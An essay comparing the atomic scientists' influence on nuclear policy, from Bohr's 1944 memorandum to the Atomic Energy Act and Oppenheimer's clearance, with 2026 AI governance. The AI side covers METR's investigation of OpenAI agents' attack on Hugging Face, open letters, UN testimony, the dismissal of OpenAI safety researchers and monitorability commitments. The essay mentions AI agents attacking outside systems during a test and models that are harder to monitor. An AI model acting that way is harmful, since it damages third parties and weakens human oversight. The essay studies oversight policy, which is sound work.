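OpenAI let outsiders investigate, which the Manhattan Project never did. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the scope, which left out its plans for preventing a repeat, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that, while drafting, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

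METR has since called for broader investigations into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These could take weeks or months and would still begin after the harm. To prevent the harm, outsiders would have to examine the test before it began and be able to delay it.

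## What the scientists tried to change, and when they succeeded

Many of the scientists who built the bomb also tried to influence what governments did with it. In 1944 and 1945 they offered private advice, most of which had little effect. After Hiroshima they lobbied Congress in public and helped to defeat the War Department's plan for controlling atomic energy. Some of them then became official advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, where they lost their most important argument, over the hydrogen bomb.

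### Private advice, 1944–1945

When Bush told Roosevelt about the British MAUD report in October 1941, he mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt preferred to leave such questions to a small committee of senior officials, and Bush told the American scientists to help make the bomb without discussing or suggesting policy. According to Ord, Bush's diaries show that he did this partly to silence Lawrence and Compton. Ord thinks this restriction was a big mistake, because politicians gave the subject so little time that scientists did much of the best thinking about it. He thinks the government should have commissioned written advice, as it later did with RAND, while remaining free to ignore it.

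Niels Bohr, who came to America with the British team at the end of 1943, expected an arms race with the Soviet Union after the war. He thought the best chance of preventing it was to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready. In a memorandum of July 1944, he proposed telling the Soviet government that the project existed and starting talks on control while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still allies. Technical details could wait until the three countries had agreed on safeguards. Ord describes this as sharing the weapon with the Soviets, which overstates what Bohr proposed.

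Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and a friend of Bohr's, put the idea to Roosevelt early in 1944 and left believing that the president wanted to hear Churchill's view. Zaidi and Dafoe say Bohr approached Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, while Ord gives the reverse order. Churchill dismissed the idea. Roosevelt was friendly and let Bohr think he agreed. In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home, rejected any disclosure, and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians, and Churchill suggested locking him up.

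Bohr's plan depended on two men. Once they had turned it down, he had nobody else to persuade, because he could not tell Congress or the public that the project existed. Ord argues that, with hindsight, trying the plan risked little, since Soviet spies were already sending Moscow the project's secrets. But the spying also limited what the plan could have achieved, because Stalin would have learned little except that his allies were willing to tell him. Nobody knows whether that would have persuaded him to accept controls.

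By late 1944 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its urgent work, and its scientists had time to think about what came next. A committee under Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist at General Electric, reported to Compton in November. The Jeffries Report dealt mainly with peacetime research and industry. It also warned that the United States could not count on keeping its lead and called for an international authority with police powers, but it had no visible effect on policy.

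James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, had joined the project on the condition that, if the United States built a bomb first, he could tell senior officials what he thought about using it. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven in Chicago that included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. The Franck Report argued that other countries would soon make their own bombs, so American safety would depend on an international agreement. It said a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed, and recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. Franck took the report to Washington, could not see Stimson, and left it with an aide. Compton attached a note pointing out that the report had not considered the lives the bomb might save by ending the war sooner. There is no good evidence that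 Stimson read the report.

By then Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use and on postwar policy, had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb against Japan without warning. The committee did ask its scientific panel (Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer) whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. But a bomb announced in advance might fail to explode, and the United States would have only a few. On 16 June the panel reported that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. It added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems, so its members seem to have accepted Bush's rule even while giving advice on policy.

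The panel also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. Truman partly followed this advice at the Potsdam conference in July, when he told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force but did not say it was atomic.

Szilard made the last attempt. On 17 July he and 69 co-signers petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in full, and to consider first whether using it would start an arms race. The petition went up through Compton and the Army, and Groves held it until 1 August, a week after the order to use the bomb had gone out. Truman never saw it. Ord writes that the petition stopped with Byrnes, but Byrnes was at Potsdam with Truman by 17 July. According to Ord, the petition's main effect was to prompt Groves to move against Szilard and dismiss many of the signers.

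If Truman had read the petition, he could easily have found scientists who disagreed with it. Teller suggested that using the bomb in war might show people how terrible it was and make a later nuclear war less likely, although most of his colleagues expected it to set a precedent. In July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. About 46 percent chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 percent chose a demonstration in America with Japanese observers. Another 15 percent wanted the most militarily effective use, and 13 percent opposed any military use. Because the poll did not define a "military demonstration", officials could count most of the laboratory as supporting an attack.

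### From the May–Johnson bill to the McMahon Act

After Hiroshima the scientists could at last speak in public, and people wanted to hear them. They also had a bill to oppose, because the Army had run the programme under wartime powers and Congress had to pass a law before anyone could run it permanently in peacetime.

On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the War Department's draft as the May–Johnson bill. It provided for nine part-time commissioners and a full-time administrator, and serving military officers could hold any of these posts. The commission would have sweeping control over nuclear research, the president could remove its members only on limited grounds, and anyone who broke its security rules risked a long prison sentence. May planned a single day of hearings, with Groves, Bush, Conant and the Secretary of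 War as the witnesses.

Scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge objected that the May-Johnson bill would keep the Army in control behind a civilian front. They expected compartmentalisation to continue into peacetime and cripple research, and they feared that other countries would take a military commission as a sign that America intended to start an arms race. The chemist Harold Urey called it "the first totalitarian bill ever written by Congress". But Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence sent a telegram endorsing it. Oppenheimer thought that even a flawed law, if it passed quickly, would let the laboratories get back to work and clear the way for international talks.

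The protests pushed May to hold a second day of hearings, where Szilard testified. Around 1 November the local groups of scientists combined into the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Its members, most of them young, opened a small office in Washington and explained fission to senators and reporters. They also worked with churches, unions and civic groups, whose members could write to Congress in far greater numbers than physicists. In December scientists in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Ord counts as a major legacy of their political work.

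The scientists had allies in the government, some of whom opposed the bill for different reasons. Truman's budget director and several White House lawyers disliked it because the president could barely control the commission it would create, and Truman stopped supporting it. Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, became chair of a new special committee on atomic energy. He hired the physicist Edward Condon as its scientific adviser, began hearings on 27 November, and on 20 December introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission.

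The scientists' position weakened in February 1946, when the public learned that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents that exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the atomic programme. Senators who had been willing to trust civilians with the bomb now worried about secrecy. In March the Republican Arthur Vandenberg won an amendment, over McMahon's objection, that created a military board with the right to review any commission action it considered relevant to defence.

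The federation and its allies said Vandenberg's amendment would give the military control indirectly, and Congress received tens of thousands of letters. Vandenberg agreed to narrow it, and the board became a liaison committee. The commission had to keep the committee informed about military uses of atomic energy, and the committee could appeal the commission's decisions to higher authority. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June, and Truman signed it two months later.

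The scientists had won civilian control. The AEC's commissioners would be full-time civilians appointed by the president, and the armed services could advise and appeal but not command. The scientists' protests probably had a good deal to do with this, since May's committee approved his bill and the House might well have passed it that autumn if nobody had objected.

The scientists lost on secrecy. McMahon's original bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information, but after the spy scandal the senators changed it to cover the "control" of information, and the final law allowed the death penalty for the gravest disclosures. The scientists also failed to get international control, which many of them cared about more than the make-up of an American commission. Oppenheimer did much of the thinking behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American plan of March 1946, but the talks with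 the Soviet Union failed. Zaidi and Dafoe write that support for such radical schemes can be broad and yet "tenuous and cynical".

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

The 1946 Act gave scientists an official advisory role through the AEC's General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Its nine members had access to classified information and to decision-makers, which Szilard and Franck had lacked. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the AEC asked the committee whether the United States should begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb.

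All eight members who attended the meeting said no. They doubted that the existing design would work, and pointed out that its tritium would have to come from reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. They thought those bombs were enough to deter a Soviet attack even if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb. They also objected on moral grounds. A hydrogen bomb's explosive power has no natural limit, so it would be useful mainly for destroying whole cities, and six of them wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi separately suggested that the United States invite other countries to join it in promising not to develop the weapon.

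Three of the five AEC commissioners also opposed a crash programme. The military chiefs, Teller and Lawrence supported one, as did McMahon, whose bill the scientists had backed. The debate was almost entirely secret. The public got its first hint on 1 November, when Senator Johnson, of the May–Johnson bill, let the subject slip on television. On 31 January 1950, after meeting his advisers for about seven minutes, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

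It is hard to say whether the committee was right. Calculations in 1950 confirmed its technical doubts by showing that the 1949 design would not work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design in 1951, and Oppenheimer and most of the others then stopped objecting. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have followed the committee's advice at little risk, since it could have caught up quickly if the Soviets had tested first. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If both were right, holding back would have been fairly safe for the United States but would not have prevented the Soviet weapon.

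Oppenheimer later lost his security clearance, partly because of his advice. In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide of McMahon's, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and in December the AEC suspended his clearance. The charges covered his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s, a false story he had told security officers in 1943 to protect a friend, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-man board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June, a day before his contract as a consultant was due to expire.

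The commissioners said they had acted because of Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his opinions. His false story was a real reason for distrust. But the AEC had reviewed most of the same evidence in 1947 and let him keep his clearance, and since then he had given advice that powerful people hated. The hearing was also unfair, because the FBI listened in on his conversations with his lawyers and the lawyers could not see some of the documents used against him. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules, but she did not rule on whether he should have kept his clearance.

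### Why lobbying worked better than advice

| | Private advice, 1944–45 | Lobbying Congress, 1945–46 | Official advice, 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Did not know about the bomb | Alarmed by Hiroshima and eager for explanations | Alarmed by the Soviet test, but mostly unaware of the debate |
| Who decided | The president and a few officials | Congress, which had to pass a law | The president |
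| Expertise | Scarce | Scarce | Scarce, but available on both sides |
| Unity | Divided | Divided at first, later largely united | United on the committee, divided outside it |
| What they asked for | Limits on using a weapon in wartime | Civilians in charge of the weapon | Giving up a weapon |

The scientists' scarce expertise cannot explain why they succeeded at some times and failed at others, because the government depended on them throughout. Their expertise got them a hearing, but officials could still overrule them. Unity seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The lobbyists of 1945 won even though three of the country's most famous physicists initially opposed them, while the advisers of 1949 agreed among themselves and lost. Still, when the wider profession is divided, officials can choose the advice they prefer, as Truman could in 1949.

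The chance to influence legislation seems to have mattered more than private advice. A single official could stop private advice by ignoring it, whereas a bill had to pass through two houses and several committees, and the scientists needed to persuade only some of the legislators involved. Public alarm helped the scientists because legislators answered to voters, but it could also hurt them, as it did after the spy scandal.

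The scientists also asked for something easier in 1946. Both bills left the United States with the bomb, so senators could support civilian control without giving up any military strength. Bohr, Franck and the 1949 advisers wanted the government to accept a risk for an agreement that might never come. Since the successful campaign had both a better opportunity and an easier request, we cannot tell from this history which mattered more.

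Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that technical experts can have great influence but need political skill, because opponents will call them naive. The federation's members learned this quickly, and they stopped lecturing senators on world government and fought instead over the wording of an amendment.

### Did their foresight improve the outcome?

Ord grants that the scientists saw the main dangers early and had some notable successes, but finds that they were "not obviously creating good effects overall". They joined the project to stop Hitler from having the only bomb, but he never came close to having one. Spies passed their technical work to the Soviet Union, which sped up the Soviet programme and helped bring on the arms race that Bohr had hoped to avoid. Many of the scientists' efforts look better if we judge them by what people knew at the time.

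Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece addressed to AI developers, is more hopeful. It takes the Manhattan Project as evidence that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. The best evidence of that influence comes from after the war. The scientists' campaign of 1945 and 1946 changed a law. Scientists also led the protests against radioactive fallout that preceded the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

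These views are compatible, because influence does not guarantee a good result. The scientists had an enormous effect as builders of the bomb, which Ord thinks may well have been harmful, and a smaller, probably beneficial effect as critics. But the two roles are hard to separate, since senators listened to the federation's members because they had built the bomb. An AI researcher who joins a frontier developer to have a say in how it behaves is making the same bargain. The atomic scientists could contribute to the weapon immediately, but they had no real say until it existed.

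### Open letters and the United Nations

In July 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,171 of them have signed. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development, so that the world would have the option of taking more time.

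The signatories were far better placed than Szilard. They could publish their letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026; roughly, "More than 1,100 OpenAI and Anthropic employees jointly call for a brake on AI"). But the industry was divided. Huxiu also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued the same day that preaching doom and centralising regulation were more dangerous, although Meta's chief scientist had signed.

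Public alarm grew in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. His post, which Osterhout (2026) reproduces in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, had 169 million views within a week. Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that warnings of an AI apocalypse draw attention away from data centres and military AI while executives grow rich.

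On 23 September Sam Altman and Dario Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both warned of losing control of AI and said a few companies should not set the limits by themselves. Altman asked for international standards and secure channels for companies and governments to report incidents. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for common standards for testing models and for agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the world could not ignore them "because they are right".

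The American government disagreed. The day before, Donald Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global institutions.

Altman and Amodei had reached the most powerful body in the UN, but, much like Bohr, they still needed the consent of a president who had already refused. Unlike Bohr, they run the companies they want governments to restrain. Both said they would slow down if they saw a threat, but ABC News notes that both companies had released new models in the preceding week. Those releases give politicians an easy reason to doubt them, though they don't prove insincerity, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. The atomic scientists of 1945 gave politicians no such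 reason for doubt because they had no product to sell.

The companies got a voluntary agreement from Washington. On 29 September six of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI safety, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. It relies on internal controls and independent audits, and Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking to self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. But auditors hired by a company depend on it for income, and a voluntary promise gives them no power to delay a test.

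AI researchers have expertise that is in short supply and a worried public, both of which helped the atomic scientists in 1946, but they lack a similar legislative opening. In 1945 the government needed a new law to continue the programme in peacetime, so the scientists could gain a great deal by blocking a bad bill. AI companies can continue their work without a new law, so anyone who wants binding limits has to get a bill passed, which is much harder than blocking one.

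AI researchers' expertise may not stay scarce either. *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If those companies are right, they will need their researchers less just as the danger the researchers warn about arrives. The atomic scientists never faced this problem, and it is a reason for AI researchers to seek firm rules soon.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

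In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what each researcher had done.

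The three gave their own account in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. As Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, tell it, each had acted within the company's normal practice at the time:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
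- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

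They also deny leaking information to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their own work. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, especially when rivals want to copy its models, and it may be unable to explain a breach without disclosing more. But the three were also working on matters that could embarrass OpenAI or restrict what it builds. OpenAI's support for regulation in general doesn't settle the question either. It had endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 of its employees had signed. According to the letter, Wang had coined the term "pacing" for it.

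Oppenheimer's case raised the same difficulty, because the AEC also said it was acting on his conduct, not his advice, and he too had done something a security officer could reasonably object to. He at least had a hearing, however unfair, and the AEC published the transcript within weeks. That let historians compare the charges with the evidence, and a later government find that the AEC had broken its own rules. The OpenAI researchers say colleagues were repeating an allegation, about a board-level memo, that nobody had ever put to the researchers themselves. If OpenAI wants its remaining staff to believe its account, it could let somebody outside its management examine the evidence and report whether the conduct matched the written policy.

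Korbak and colleagues worried most about how the dismissals would affect others. They wrote that employees no longer knew what was allowed, and asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict what outside auditors could see. In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

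OpenAI did not end that work. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them, along with rules for settling disputes, publishing results and talking to employees. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that they do not have the access Altman pledged. He also notes that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the stronger promise Altman made two weeks before the accord.

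## Civilian control under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) states in its first section that nobody could yet determine how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society, and that any law on the subject would need revising. The same section makes defence the "paramount objective", ahead of public welfare, free competition and world peace, so the civilians whom the scientists had fought to put in charge would be running a weapons programme.

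### Five commissioners and two committees

The Act put five civilian commissioners in charge of the atomic program, which a general had run. The president nominated them and chose their chairman, and the Senate had to confirm them. They could hold no other job. After an initial two years, they would serve staggered five-year terms, which made it hard for a new president to replace them all at once. According to the Arms Control Association, Stimson's Interim Committee had wanted a more military commission in the summer of 1945, with four Army and Navy officers among its nine members.

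The president could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress had used the same words for the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that they barred a president from dismissing a commissioner over policy. The limit was odd, since Truman had dropped the May–Johnson bill partly because it protected commissioners from him. McMahon's bill of December 1945 had left them open to removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, so the limit must have come back during revision. But Truman gained other powers. He appointed the general manager, who ran the agency from day to day. He set the yearly output of fissile material, and the AEC could make bombs only with his express consent, renewed at least once a year.

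Commissioners did not have to be scientists, and only one of the first five, Robert Bacher, was. Congress created the General Advisory Committee, nine civilians appointed by the president for six-year terms, to supply scientific expertise. The committee had great influence at first. Oppenheimer, its chairman, later testified that its members soon decided, with some melancholy, that the AEC's main job was "to provide atomic weapons and good atomic weapons and many atomic weapons", and the commissioners agreed. But the committee could only advise, and Truman overruled it on the hydrogen bomb.

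The Military Liaison Committee guarded against civilians withholding information from the armed forces. It decided for itself which matters were military, and it could appeal to the president through the Secretary of War or the Navy. A military officer also headed the AEC's Division of Military Application.

Truman chose David Lilienthal as the AEC's first chairman. Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, and had helped to write the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international control. Kenneth McKellar, a Tennessee senator who had fought him for years over the TVA, used the confirmation hearings to suggest that he sympathised with Communism. Robert Taft, a leading Republican, thought him too soft on the Soviet Union. The AEC took over the bomb programme on 1 January 1947, but the Senate did not confirm Lilienthal until 9 April, by 50 votes to 31, so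 for three months the AEC had a chairman whom the Senate might still reject. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused him of "incredible mismanagement", but a majority of the congressional committee that investigated the charge rejected it. Senators had used his confirmation in 1947 to test his toughness, which gave later commissioners a good reason not to look soft.

Supporters of the Act had feared that a military agency would start an unthinking arms race, but civilian control did not prevent one, as Wellerstein (2012) notes in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*. He reports that the AEC had fissile material for 13 bombs in 1947 and that the country had about 1,000 bombs by the time Eisenhower took office in 1953. According to the Nuclear Museum, the AEC's task by the summer of 1947 was to keep fissile material flowing from Hanford and Oak Ridge and to step up weapons research at Los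 Alamos. No AEC reactor made usable electricity until 1951.

### Owning the plants, the material and the patents

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned all fissile material in the United States and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. A private researcher who lawfully produced some would receive fair payment but could not keep ownership of it. Laboratories and hospitals could borrow material from the AEC, but never enough for a weapon. These rules kept private citizens from building a bomb and companies from monopolizing the fuel.

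Congress treated uranium ore more leniently because the government needed people to look for it, and state ownership would have given them little reason to do so. Mining companies could own the ore and needed a licence only to transfer it after it was mined. The AEC could guarantee prices, and it could not demand reports on small quantities if this would discourage prospectors.

Groves's system of private operators survived. The AEC could hire companies to run its plants as long as they accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. Union Carbide stayed at Oak Ridge, and General Electric had already replaced DuPont at Hanford.

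Patents took up much of the debate in Congress, where members worried that the AEC would shut private enterprise out of the new technology. Congress banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Otherwise a patent holder might have delayed weapons production or charged heavily for it. Inventors had to report such discoveries to the AEC, usually within 60 days. The AEC could license patents on civilian inventions to others if the public interest required it, and the owner received a royalty. In 1953 the AEC paid Fermi and his Italian colleagues about $300,000 for their prewar patent on slowing neutrons.

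The government's monopoly on fissionable material did what Congress wanted, since no private American built a bomb. It was also easy to define, because Congress could name plutonium and enriched uranium and let the Atomic Energy Commission add any other material that could release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Many members of Congress were uneasy about the power they were giving the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Representative Clare Boothe Luce told the House that they were torn between distaste for the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear of what might happen without it. Their safeguard was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to one party. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, and the AEC had to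 keep it "fully and currently informed".

Congress said little about the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy before creating it. Green and Rosenthal, in a 1961 study that the Congressional Research Service draws on, suspect that the drafters had in mind a wartime precedent in which four committee chairmen secretly approved the Manhattan Project's funding. The committee did little for its first three years, but from late 1949, after the Soviet atomic test, it pressed the AEC to expand.

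The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could write legislation. It sent the same bill to both chambers, and if the chambers still disagreed, its own members settled the difference. Its members also had access to secrets that other legislators did not. Stuart Symington sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many atomic weapons the military had, and where they were, only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

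The committee used this position to share in decisions while officials were still making them. From 1951, certain agreements to exchange atomic information with other countries had to go to the committee 30 days before they could take effect, and Congress later extended the practice to other decisions. When Eisenhower needed a new AEC chairman in 1958, the committee agreed to John McCone only after he assured its members that he shared their view of how to run the agency. McCone later sided with them even against the president's budget.

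But the committee's members also promoted the technology they oversaw. They pushed for nuclear power and nuclear submarines, and did not accept budget ceilings that ruled out programmes they favoured. Green and Rosenthal traced the members' influence partly to a "positive sense of mission". Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the submarine programme, had over the committee. One of its own members, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. In the 1970s the public grew worried about reactor safety, and critics called the committee a salesman for the industry. Congress abolished it in August 1977.

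The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was a strong check on presidents who wanted to do less with atomic energy, but it did little to limit the programme's growth. This was partly because it had a monopoly on information in Congress. Officials could not easily mislead the committee, but hardly any other members of Congress knew enough to question it.

### Who held the bombs

Under the Act, the AEC kept the bombs unless the president directed it to deliver them to the armed forces. The military therefore wrote war plans for a weapon it did not possess. According to Wellerstein, officers could not look at a bomb casing without a full FBI investigation.

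This arrangement was workable because the fissile core of an early bomb could be kept separate from the casing and explosives, so the military could have nearly all of a bomb and still be unable to set off a nuclear explosion. The dates below come from Wellerstein, from The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, and from a summary of the AEC's account that the White House aide Samuel Belk sent to the national security adviser in 1961 (Belk, in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

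| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1947 | The AEC takes over the whole stockpile |
| June 1950 | Truman gives the military 90 bombs without cores, for training |
| April 1951 | Truman authorises the transfer of complete bombs to the military; nine go to Guam |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower gives the military enough cores for the casings it already has |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower leaves the most powerful of the dispersed weapons, those above 600 kilotons, with the AEC |
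| Spring 1956 | Eisenhower approves automatic transfer of the whole stockpile in an emergency |
| 1959 | The Defense Department gains control of all dispersed weapons, including the most powerful |
| 1961 | The military holds about 90 percent of some 18,000 weapons |

Truman at first resisted military custody of the bomb. In July 1948 he told his advisers that it "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people", and that they could not treat it as a military weapon. He changed his mind during the Korean War and decided on the transfer to Guam without consulting the AEC. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, he called in Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, on 6 April 1951 to explain the decision. Dean believed the transfer ended the AEC's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve.

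Civilian custody ended gradually rather than by a single decision, and Wellerstein gives several reasons why. The Soviet bomb made speed seem more important, and later commissioners fought less hard for civilian custody than Lilienthal had. New bombs also had sealed cores, so their parts could no longer be kept in different places, though he notes that engineers could have designed them differently if civilian custody had been the priority. By June 1956 the AEC was naming military officers as its "custodians", so a weapon could formally be in civilian custody while soldiers held it. By its own account, the AEC made no concerted effort to invoke civilian control after the spring of 1956.

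### Custody, use and the president

Custody is physical possession of a weapon, which is different from the authority to use it. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the Act contains nothing about use.

The president's authority over the use of atomic bombs dates from 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when General George Marshall told Groves not to release another bomb on Japan "without express authority from the President". This did not become general policy for three years. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, was still asking whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff might order an atomic attack themselves. That September the National Security Council adopted a document called NSC-30, which left the decision to the president. In 1950 the White House announced that, "by law", only the president could authorise the bomb's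 use, but no such law existed.

While the AEC had custody of the bombs, this reinforced the president's authority because officers had no bombs to use without his approval. Once the military had custody, presidents had to rely on officers to obey orders. Eisenhower also authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking him.

On the biggest questions, civilian control meant control by the president. Truman overruled most of the commissioners on the hydrogen bomb, and he moved bombs to Guam without asking any of them. His authority did not depend on civilian custody, since the Army still had the bombs when he stopped the atomic attacks on Japan in August 1945.

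Civilian control probably added some protection between 1947 and 1951. Wellerstein thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to distrust the military's enthusiasm for the bomb, and suspects that a more casual attitude could have been disastrous in Europe or Asia. The AEC gave Truman an agency that would argue with the generals, and any transfer of weapons to the military required a deliberate decision from him. This protected the country against officers acting alone or rushing a president who had doubts, but not against a president who wanted the weapons moved. The Joint Committee could oppose presidents, but it usually wanted a bigger programme than they did.

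### The break with Britain

The Act also cut off Britain, America's closest wartime partner. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, each country needed the other's consent before using the bomb against anyone else. A year later Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. But the Act barred the AEC from giving fissile material to any foreign government. It also barred exchanges of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place, and its secrecy clauses covered weapons design.

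A treaty or agreement could override the Act only if it came after the Act and the Senate or Congress approved it. The wartime agreements did not qualify because they were secret promises between two leaders, and few members of Congress knew of them. McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. A year later the two governments cancelled what was left of the Quebec terms, including Britain's say over American use, in return for a limited exchange of technical information. They were discussing a closer partnership when the British arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950, which made Congress even less willing to share. Britain tested a bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, after its scientists had spent years rediscovering what Americans already knew, including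 some things British scientists had helped discover.

After Sputnik, Eisenhower wanted to pool Western research. A July 1958 amendment to the Act allowed the United States to share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" by itself, and only Britain met that test. The Act had delayed a British bomb without preventing it, and Congress then rewarded Britain for building one. Other allies could conclude that they would get American help only after building a bomb.

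### Two designs for an AI agency

Two proposals from September 2026 would create a US civilian body for AI. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, sketches a commission modelled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He calls his notes tentative and leaves open whether the commission should license AI companies and whether fees from them should fund it.

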